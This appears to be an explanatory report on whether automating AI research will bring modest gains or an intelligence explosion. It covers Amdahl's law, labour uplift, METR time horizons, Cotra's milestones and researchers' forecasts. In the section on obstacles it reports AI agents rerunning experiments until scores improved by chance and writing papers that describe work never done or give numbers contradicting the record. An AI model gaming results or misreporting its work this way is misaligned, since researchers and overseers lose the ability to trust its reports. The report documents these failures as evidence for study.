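# Will AI research automation stay close to present practice or greatly speed up AI progress?

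## What it means to automate AI research, and how a speedup is measured

AI research automation means giving AI systems the work of developing new AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already give part of this work to their own models, often before releasing them to the public. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held on the subject in July 2025. It says that some observers see the early stages of a loop in which AI improves AI, while others see something closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

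I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described such a loop in an essay published in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The usual name for the loop today is recursive self-improvement.

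### The research cycle

Most AI research is experimental. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages, roughly following interviews with AI researchers that David Owen published in 2024. First, a researcher comes up with ideas and ranks them. One idea might be that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Second, the researcher designs the experiment, which in practice means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, the researcher runs it. A small experiment may need little more than a command, but a large one runs on many machines, and somebody has to watch for signs of failure and sometimes step in. Finally, the researcher reads the results and drops the idea, tries a variant, or tests it again at a larger scale.

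Companies tend to split this work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, choose between experiments and interpret surprises, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments running and look for bugs. Toner and colleagues note that the roles overlap. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a much finer breakdown. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). A rating of 3 means that AI does large chunks while a person directs it closely. The authors rated the tasks using their own judgement, and they warn that the list may become outdated. For instance, AI systems may not need to write memos on their findings if they can share them with each other in some other way.

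### Computing power

The third stage of the cycle requires a lot of computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and experiment compute is the computing power used for the trial runs beforehand. Both rely on the same limited stock of chips, which is also needed to serve customers. If a researcher can now code ten experiments in a day but has enough chips for only two, the other eight can't be run that day.

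Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. In an example from Chan and colleagues, if reaching a fixed benchmark score takes half as much computing power this year as last year, compute efficiency has doubled. This improvement is a compute multiplier of 2, because it helps as much as doubling the number of chips. Effective compute combines gains in computing power and algorithmic efficiency by multiplying them. A company that trains its next model with three times the computing power and with algorithms twice as efficient has raised its effective compute sixfold.

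Some companies have begun to track these quantities, so they are now one of the few direct measures of how fast research is moving. They are a much weaker guide to how close AI is to doing the research itself. Forecasters have extrapolated the trend in effective compute to the point where it would produce an automated researcher, but Epoch AI points out that nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match the best human researchers.

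### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Public claims about AI research automation usually report one of four numbers, and one can be large even when the next is small.

The easiest measure to collect is the share of tasks that AI does or of code that it writes. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of the new code at Google. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that work is faster, because engineers might spend as long checking the code as they once spent writing it.

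Time saved on a single task is a more relevant measure. Anthropic says its security engineers resolve certain faults three times as fast when they give the error records to its Claude model. These faults used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading by hand. How much this matters depends on how many such faults occur in a week and what other work the engineers do. People also choose to use AI for tasks it does well, so the examples they report are not a representative sample of their work.

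Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work, across their whole job, to get done without AI what they now do with it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this "serial" uplift. He distinguishes it from "parallel" uplift, which is how many times more researchers would be needed to do the same work without AI (Kwa, 2026). The two can differ a good deal because many experiments depend on the result of the one before, so ten people working at normal speed cannot always do in a day what one person working ten times faster could.

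The last measure is the progress speedup of a company or of the field, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. A progress speedup can come from more chips or staff as well as from AI, so identifying its cause requires separate evidence.

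### From faster tasks to faster progress

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, connects the time saved on some tasks to the speed of the whole. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose AI makes half of the work in a researcher's 40-hour week ten times faster. Those 20 hours shrink to 2 and the other 20 do not change, so the week's work takes 22 hours and the researcher goes only about 1.8 times faster overall. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the week's work takes 7.6 hours and the overall speedup is about 5.3 times, rising to about 9.2 times if AI speeds up 99% of the work.

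| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | That share goes 100 times faster | That share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the top row, once half of the work is ten times faster, making it instant adds little. The big gains come from automating more of the work. With very fast AI, going from 90% to 99% of the work raises the overall speedup from about 9 times to 50. People with opposite expectations can both appeal to the law because it predicts modest gains for as long as a sizeable part of the job resists automation, and a steep rise if that part is ever automated. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* calculated that if AI gives little help with activities making up just 1% of AI research, progress can go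 at most 100 times faster. The contributor added that an AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could make up for some of the slow steps.

That concession reflects a limit of the law, which assumes that research always needs the same mix of work, although researchers can change the mix. When code becomes easier to produce, they may try many variants instead of thinking hard about which to build. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when the mix cannot change.

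Kwa used this idea to estimate labour uplift from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the mix of code and other work were fixed, code could not have risen eightfold. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the other work, and would need only twice as much code to go with it. So either the mix has changed or much of the new code is worth less than the old code. In Kwa's central model, the mix has changed, and research output is the amount of code raised to the power 0.5 times the amount of other work raised to the power 0.5. If the other work stays constant, labour uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2.

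A labour uplift doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs chips. Kwa borrowed a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. Eight times the code, which amounts to a labour uplift of 2.8, then makes research about 1.8 times faster. (The match with the first Amdahl example is a coincidence.) Doubling the pace would take a labour uplift of about 3.5. By the same formula, tripling a company's computing power with no help from AI would multiply the pace by 1.6, so growth in chips can easily be mistaken for an effect of automation.

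The weakest part of Kwa's estimate is the eightfold increase in code. Kwa concedes that AI tends to write longer code for the same job and that researchers now produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, objected that plausible adjustments for both would reduce the increase to about 2.5 times. With that figure, the same two formulas give a labour uplift of 1.6 and a pace only 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's uplift could also be too low, because he assumed that AI does nothing for the half of the job that is not coding. If AI makes that half 1.3 times faster, the original uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

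### Time horizon

Another way to follow the trend is to measure how long a task AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

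*Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists the best system's time horizon by year: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, around 6 hours in 2025 and around 12 hours by early 2026. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the tasks are too easy to measure them accurately. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

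The number measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work unattended. When AI can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon means even odds on two-hour tasks on average, but the odds vary from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small, old language model, which such tests can capture, with running five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

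### Full automation

Automation is complete when the company no longer needs its researchers. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a more precise test: AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the 25% is arbitrary, and *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026) sets out three graded milestones around it.

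AI reaches *adequacy* when research would still progress, however slowly, without any humans. No major sector of the economy has reached this point. Tractors have multiplied what a farm can produce, but farms would still harvest nothing if all their workers stopped. AI reaches *parity* when removing it would slow research more than removing the people would. Cotra places full automation somewhat beyond parity. AI reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed up research, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders a computer.

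In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy and that agents left to themselves would get badly stuck within weeks. But she would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that adequacy had been reached. It would be hard to notice, since no company has a reason to hand its research to systems that can barely do it. She guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later.

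### Three possible outcomes

Full automation and a large speedup can each happen without the other. A company could triple its pace while still needing its staff, or it could automate everything and gain little because chips or the difficulty of the remaining problems limited its progress. The dispute is about how much AI speeds up progress, and the answers fall into three ranges.

AI may speed up research only a little, never doubling its pace for long. The pace may instead settle at a few times what it was before. At a steady factor of three, three years would bring nine years' worth of progress at the old rate. Or the speedup may keep growing. If it were twofold in the first year and doubled every year after that, the first three years would bring fourteen years' worth of progress, and the fourth would add sixteen more.

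Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop often talked past each other because they had different mechanisms in mind. On one account, AI never automates some activities, and these hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law. On another, research keeps needing new kinds of human contribution, so people could remain central even while progress is very rapid. Those who expect an explosion think AI will take over a growing fraction of the work and clear each bottleneck as it comes, raising the productivity boost from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold. Progress could also fizzle despite the same automation, if each round of research yields too little to sustain the next. Once AI does all the research, whether progress explodes or fizzles depends largely on the returns parameter, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

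## The view that automation will stay close to present practice

Six of the eight AI researchers David Owen interviewed for Epoch AI in 2024 expected AI to keep helping them over the next five years without taking over any significant part of their work. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes these one-hour conversations with people from large AI companies, universities, open-source projects and a start-up, four of whom had helped to develop large language models. The interviews are now dated, since the best AI system's time horizon that year was about 40 minutes and one participant gave GPT-4 as an example of a capable model. But the participants' reasons are worth describing in full because most of them recur in the sceptical arguments of 2025 and 2026.

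Two participants expected little effect. They thought AI might help with easier software engineering but not much with research. One of them called a 20 to 50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound. Four participants expected better assistants that would speed up coding but take over few whole tasks. The other two expected that within five years agents would write the code and run the experiments from a researcher's description in plain language. One of these two imagined a large model that also managed the code base and perhaps the next training run.

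These forecasts are closer together than they look. The two optimists' accounts of how they spent their time suggested that such agents could do half or more of their work, and by Amdahl's law, automating half of a job at most doubles its speed. The 20 to 50% figure applied only to an AI that works alongside a researcher. The participant thought the real question was when AI would start to replace labour instead of complementing it, and said that the acceleration could then be sudden and substantial.

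All eight participants expected the gains to come from engineering. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the interviews, reports that planning and forming hypotheses took up little of their time, although six stressed how much this work mattered. Coding and debugging took far longer, and one participant guessed that debugging was about 70% of coding time. AI therefore seemed likely to take over many hours of work while leaving people to decide what the work should be.

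### The obstacles

The participants named five things AI systems would have to get better at. Two participants added a sixth obstacle that better AI would not remove.

| Obstacle | Participants who raised it | Of these, how many expected substantial improvement within five years | Work that it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Handing over an experiment and trusting the result |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 | Improving a model when nobody has specified how |
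| Long context | 3 | 1 | Changing a large existing code base |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 | Design decisions that affect many parts of a system |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 | New training methods and very large training runs |
| The researcher's own understanding | 2 | – | Debugging and interpreting work that nobody has done before |

Users have to spend time checking an unreliable agent's work. Suppose a task takes 10 hours by hand, checking the agent's version takes 4, and the researcher has to redo the work one time in three. The task then takes the researcher about 7.3 hours on average, so the agent saves roughly a quarter of the time. If checking took 7 hours, using the agent would take longer on average than doing the task by hand.

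Checking an agent's work is especially awkward in research because the cause of a failed experiment can be unclear. One participant imagined asking an agent to test a method from a paper. If the agent reports that the method failed, the researcher learns nothing unless they can tell whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake.

People still have to check the work of AI research agents. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two leading models to invent a training technique and had to check all their results by hand. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until their scores improved by chance. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had agents write 135 follow-up papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and materials science. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers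 that contradicted the recorded evidence.

Open-ended planning matters when a task has a goal but no list of steps. In one participant's example, a model scores 75% on a test, the company needs 80%, and the agent has to work out how to get there. The participant expected such tasks to become more common and to be harder to automate than well-defined ones.

Long context was cited as an obstacle partly in response to companies advertising context windows large enough for an entire code base. A context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once. One participant objected that a model able to take in a text may not be able to use it well. Changing a large system, for example, requires knowing which distant parts of the code the change will affect.

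One participant's example of deep reasoning was writing low-level code for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The programmer looks for an abstraction that can express most of deep learning and suits the hardware. The participant found GPT-4's reasoning "a little bit too shallow" for this.

Novel research is harder to automate because models do worst on tasks far from their training data. Some training methods fail on small models and work only on large ones, so few people have tried them. Other knowledge never reaches a research paper. One participant spent much of the working day on faults in large computing clusters, which papers rarely mention.

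Recent results suggest that novelty is still a weakness for AI. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, summarises an experiment in which raters compared 936 studies by AI agents with recent human preprints. The raters scored the agents' studies higher on rigour but lower on novelty and significance. In the test by Owen and Bye, the best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had recently invented. But Owen and Bye also described progress as exceptionally fast and thought models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

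The sixth obstacle is that researchers learn from writing code themselves. When they write code for something that has never been done, they notice every decision they make, and remembering those decisions helps them when something goes wrong later. If an agent writes the code, the researcher may have to study it closely to reach the same understanding, which uses up part of the time saved. This would be true even if the agent made no mistakes, as long as people still direct the research.

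### Two predictions that need different evidence

Owen also asked the participants to imagine that AI could already do two specific jobs. In one, an agent replaces a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates the words of a text to one another, with a version that needs less computation, then trains the model further and reports how well it performs. In the other, the agent finds a fault that appears when several operations run on a graphics processor at the same time. Six participants expected an agent that could do one or both jobs to have a substantial effect on their work, but the two pessimists did not. One of them estimated that automating the attention experiment would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Owen inferred that the pessimists might well agree with their colleagues about what AI would be able to do, but doubt that it would help much.

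The sceptical view therefore contains two predictions: that AI will be unable to do the harder parts of research, and that AI will do much of the work but progress will hardly speed up. If an AI system completes a good research project alone, the first prediction is wrong, but research might still move no faster than before. Testing the second prediction requires measuring the pace of progress at companies where AI already does a large share of the work. Many sceptics make both predictions, so evidence against their view often refutes only one of them.

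### Why AI might be unable to do the work

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, argued for this view in detail in *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in 2025. The article responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which coding agents develop into research agents and AI progress becomes twice as fast, then eventually a hundred times as fast. Lambert called this very unlikely.

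Lambert began with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. He argued that a steep rise in scores shows less general improvement than many people think, because companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals. They can't train on the test questions themselves, but they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical. A rising score then shows that researchers can solve a problem once they concentrate on it. It is much weaker evidence that the model could solve problems nobody has prepared it for, and research consists largely of such problems.

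Lambert also thought AI research was poorly suited to superhuman performance. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, learned in a closed world with fixed rules and a clear winner. Parts of AI research resemble this, such as reducing a model's prediction error or using chips more efficiently, but in Lambert's experience most of the work is messier. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes start a large training run on a hunch. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Nobody had been aiming for that, so an AI system would not have found it by optimising a score. Lambert thought optimising narrow scores makes a model somewhat better but would not have given anyone the idea of training GPT-3.

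Part of this case was out of date by November 2026. Lambert repeated a question that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had never made a discovery. In a reply to critics, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) described GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, but unable to edit his videos.

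Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a newer version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but it may take months of experiments to show whether a research idea is any good. They point out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks, so scores could rise quickly even if AI still couldn't do open-ended research.

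Kapoor and other colleagues tested this by giving an AI system the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*, the original researchers scored the system's results 2 and 1 out of 6. The system handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments in a few days, but settled on hypotheses too early. Two projects are a small sample, and the team is still improving the system and repeating the test.

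Much depends on how verifiable AI research is. One critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that improving a score is the easy part and that most of the work is defining a score worth improving. Researchers have to turn a vague idea such as "good judgement" into something a computer can measure, without leaving loopholes that a model can exploit. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He thinks a real advance in AI improves results on many such measures at once. If Patel is right, AI research is, like mathematics, the kind of verifiable field in which AI has advanced fastest. But his examples measure the finished model, and researchers still have to decide which of many possible experiments might improve it.

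### Why little might follow even if AI can do it

AI can save researchers time without completing whole research projects alone, as Daniel Paleka argued in a 2025 set of short essays that includes *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*. Paleka thinks companies could make their researchers much faster by having AI write code from instructions, run and monitor experiments, and notice suspicious results. None of this would require a new invention in machine learning. An agent's failure on whole projects is therefore weak evidence about how much a company's research is speeding up.

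Paleka still expected the gains to arrive gradually. Every company that wants to win the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and has little reason to automate anything else first, except to earn or raise money. With so much effort, they are unlikely to have missed easy gains. Teachers and fiction writers could see a more abrupt change, because companies will turn to their work later and with much better models.

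This argument concerns only how suddenly progress speeds up, and steady improvements can still add up to a large speedup. It is also weaker when a new model can suddenly do something no earlier model could, because nobody had the chance to use that ability before. Paleka did not claim to know whether progress would be smooth throughout, and thought this depended on how much factors outside research would hold companies back.

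Earlier automation gives a more direct reason to expect small effects. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) notes that researchers have continuously automated their programming, first with specialised software libraries and more recently with language models, yet the benefits were marginal and no explosion of scientific progress followed. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is low.

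The precedent is evidence about partial automation, but it can't settle what happens when AI does nearly all the work. Software libraries left people to choose the experiments and interpret the results, so Amdahl's law would predict modest gains. Epoch AI called its own evidence low-quality and did not rule out that AI research might be an exception.

Epoch AI's main claim was that an AI able to do all kinds of work would create most of its value outside research. It estimated that R&D accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, or about 0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. Epoch AI also expected many ordinary jobs to be automated before research, because research takes more than abstract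 reasoning. By its count, abstract reasoning alone is enough for only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks.

Both points are weaker when applied to AI research. AI researchers do most of their work on computers and don't have to prepare tissue samples. And even if R&D contributes little to national productivity, it could still contribute a lot to the next AI model. Epoch AI's main argument about AI research itself was that experiments need computing power, so if extra thinking can't easily replace them, software progress slows until companies obtain more chips.

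Lambert also argued that the leading companies are so short of chips that they are unlikely to let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of them freely. He expected people and AI to work closely together for at least a few years, and concluded that "it will not be an obvious acceleration". He proposed watching how companies divide their chips between research and customers. If a little more computing power for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would put research well ahead of serving customers, so a growing share of chips for customers would count against an explosion.

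By March 2026 Lambert had come to accept that AI systems help to improve themselves, but he still denied that this leads to a fast takeoff. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* grants that superhuman coding assistants have overturned many earlier claims about what it takes to build large models, and that AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs. These concessions weaken the prediction that AI will be unable to do the work, at least for coding, so his case depends more on the prediction that little will follow even if it can.

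Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) that even fully autonomous AI research would not lead to runaway progress, because the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

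Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the main delay comes after the research is done, because the pace of change in society depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this position earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

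Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument about organisations is compatible with a large speedup in progress inside AI companies. If they are right, hospitals, courts and most businesses would feel the effects much later. Habits and approval procedures also slow AI companies down, but these companies have unusually strong reasons to change them.

### The odds of an explosion

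In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel (2026) hosted in November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", an outcome that sceptics doubt. In this scenario, AI recursively improves itself using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, and progress continues through many tenfold improvements before it stalls. Ten years of progress might then take six months.

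Erdil thought the existing evidence was too limited to justify high confidence in such a loop and gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Patel, summarizing the discussion, gives 2040 as Erdil's median date for "full automation" but doesn't define the term.

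Erdil's odds are compatible with large gains. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speedup. If the pace of progress settled at three times its old level, there would be no software-only singularity and Erdil's doubts would have proved correct, just as they would if AI had no effect on the pace. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Neither saw a huge difference between their probabilities, and both thought that even the lower one called for serious planning. Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI systems could beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

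## The view that engineers and researchers underestimate the change

Much of the case for modest gains comes from people describing their own jobs. Lambert drew on his experience of training Tülu 3, and Owen's participants on how they spent their working days. Another view is that such people know the work well but are poor judges of how far it will change. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who write the code and run the experiments judge what AI will do for them by the tools they have now.
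2. They think of the job as the list of tasks they do now.
3. The tools will improve a great deal, and people will reorganise the job around them.
4. So their forecasts tend to be too low.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that engineers and researchers fail to allow for better tools and don't make an opposite error large enough to cancel that failure.

People usually make only parts of this argument. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One participant, a former employee of a leading AI company, came close to making the whole argument, saying that people inside the companies remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and remember the objections of the time, which "just turned out to be false". Julian Schrittwieser,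 who worked on AlphaGo, has made a similar complaint about politicians and journalists. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI "bubble" to early reactions to COVID-19, when commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend had made it obvious.

People who reason the way the argument describes are easy to find. A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that his account of rapid progress was "not what I am seeing at all". An employee of a leading company, interviewed by Field and colleagues, pictured future systems as today's coding assistants with a three- to fivefold gain in speed.

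But most of the 25 expected the tools to change. Seventeen described AI moving from help with programming to autonomous research, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. If being close to the work caused people to underestimate the change, the company researchers should have been more doubtful than the academics. The argument therefore fits academics and ordinary software engineers better than the people who build the most capable models.

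Company researchers may expect more change because they have seen more. Participants also mentioned that people who expect great change tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies answerable to investors have reasons to exaggerate. The sample may also lean toward people who expect great change, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

### Expecting growth in a straight line

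One proposed cause of low forecasts is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it multiplies by a similar factor each year. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, then asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the correct answer is around 22,000. Two-thirds of the participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to participants beforehand didn't improve their estimates.

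Later studies found the bias in ordinary decisions. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) estimated that about a third of Americans ignore compounding altogether when they think about savings. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found that Americans similarly underestimated the spread of the coronavirus, but that warning people about the bias improved their estimates.

The bias would lead to large errors about AI. The best system's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about 6 hours in 2025, a gain of a little over 5 hours. Adding the same gain again gives about 11 hours for the end of 2026, but the best system had already passed that level in February.

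AI researchers have sometimes encouraged this mistake by measuring progress as a share of the distance to human ability. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* says that the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how much of that distance their field had covered. A typical answer was 5 to 10% in twenty years, which implies that reaching human ability would take another two to four centuries at that rate.

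Researchers now more often plot AI progress on a logarithmic scale, which turns a constant doubling time into a straight line and makes the bias easy to avoid. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that the time horizon was doubling every four months and might need five more doublings to reach 40 hours. At that rate, it would reach 40 hours around the spring of 2027.

Forecasters can assume exponential growth and still underestimate progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a forecast she had made on 14 January. The best measured time horizon was then about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked faster, she chose 24 hours as her median, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours.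 By 5 March she expected more than 100 hours by December.

Cotra mistakenly expected the doubling time to stay close to its old value, so exponential growth bias doesn't explain her error. The new measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

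### Obstacles and their solutions

Noticing that a model reasons badly is easier than imagining the training method that will fix it. Two of Owen's participants named deep reasoning as an obstacle, and neither expected much improvement within five years. A few weeks after Owen published the interviews, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Models trained this way later solved mathematical problems far beyond GPT-4's ability. They may still struggle with what concerned the participants, design decisions that affect many parts of a large system, but both participants plainly expected too little improvement.

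The opposite can also happen, when a demonstration makes an ability obvious but its weaknesses take weeks to emerge. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at the AI company Thinking Machines, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that people are amazed by a new model and think it is human-level AI at last, but after about a month of use it starts to seem dumb. He said this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra added that people used to imagine that an AI that could win at chess or solve hard mathematics would transform the world, but that each success mattered less than they had hoped.

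So whether people overestimate or underestimate the change may depend on when they are asked. Engineers have seen a new model's best results in the first week and have a list of its failures by the third month, but at both times they know little about the model that will replace it.

### Asking about today's tasks

Owen asked researchers which parts of their current work AI could take over, and acknowledged that it was unclear how much this would speed up whole projects. One participant had spent at least a month programming different versions of an attention method. An agent that could write them overnight would save most of that month. It would also let the researcher test dozens of versions that had never seemed worth the effort, a benefit that a forecast based on hours saved leaves out.

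Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies had to imagine a different way of working. In this scenario, each employee is replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the company's research labour by 900. Computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate.

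| Researcher | How many times faster a past project would have gone | How many times faster AI would progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 over 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 over 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 over 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years' worth, about 3 over 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 over 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 over 10 years' worth |

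Most of these numbers are far above the 20 to 50% that one of Owen's participants called extremely optimistic. But that figure was for an assistant, while Forethought's scenario replaced the whole staff. Forethought also thought its five participants were most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

Their explanations are more useful than the numbers. Most of the work in a small experiment is programming it, so researchers could run many more if code took almost no effort to write. One researcher thought that avoiding experiments that answer a misguided question would save a lot. But none of them expected all that extra labour to give more than a twentyfold speedup, because experiments would still take time to run. One said that experiments were already queued for computing power. Even a thousand tests on small models could also miss methods that work only on large ones.

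A list of tasks can also make automation look easier than it is. Paleka wrote in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that large research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", work that doesn't fit neatly into any category. If AI can do nine of the ten tasks on a list, the unlisted work may still take up much of the week. A list of today's tasks leaves out this work as well as new ways of working.

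### The electric motor

The best-known example of a delayed gain from reorganisation is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who adopted electricity replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but left the work much as before.

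The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They no longer had to place machines along a shaft, so they could arrange them in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. They could also stop one machine for repairs without stopping a whole row. Productivity growth in US manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of these motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

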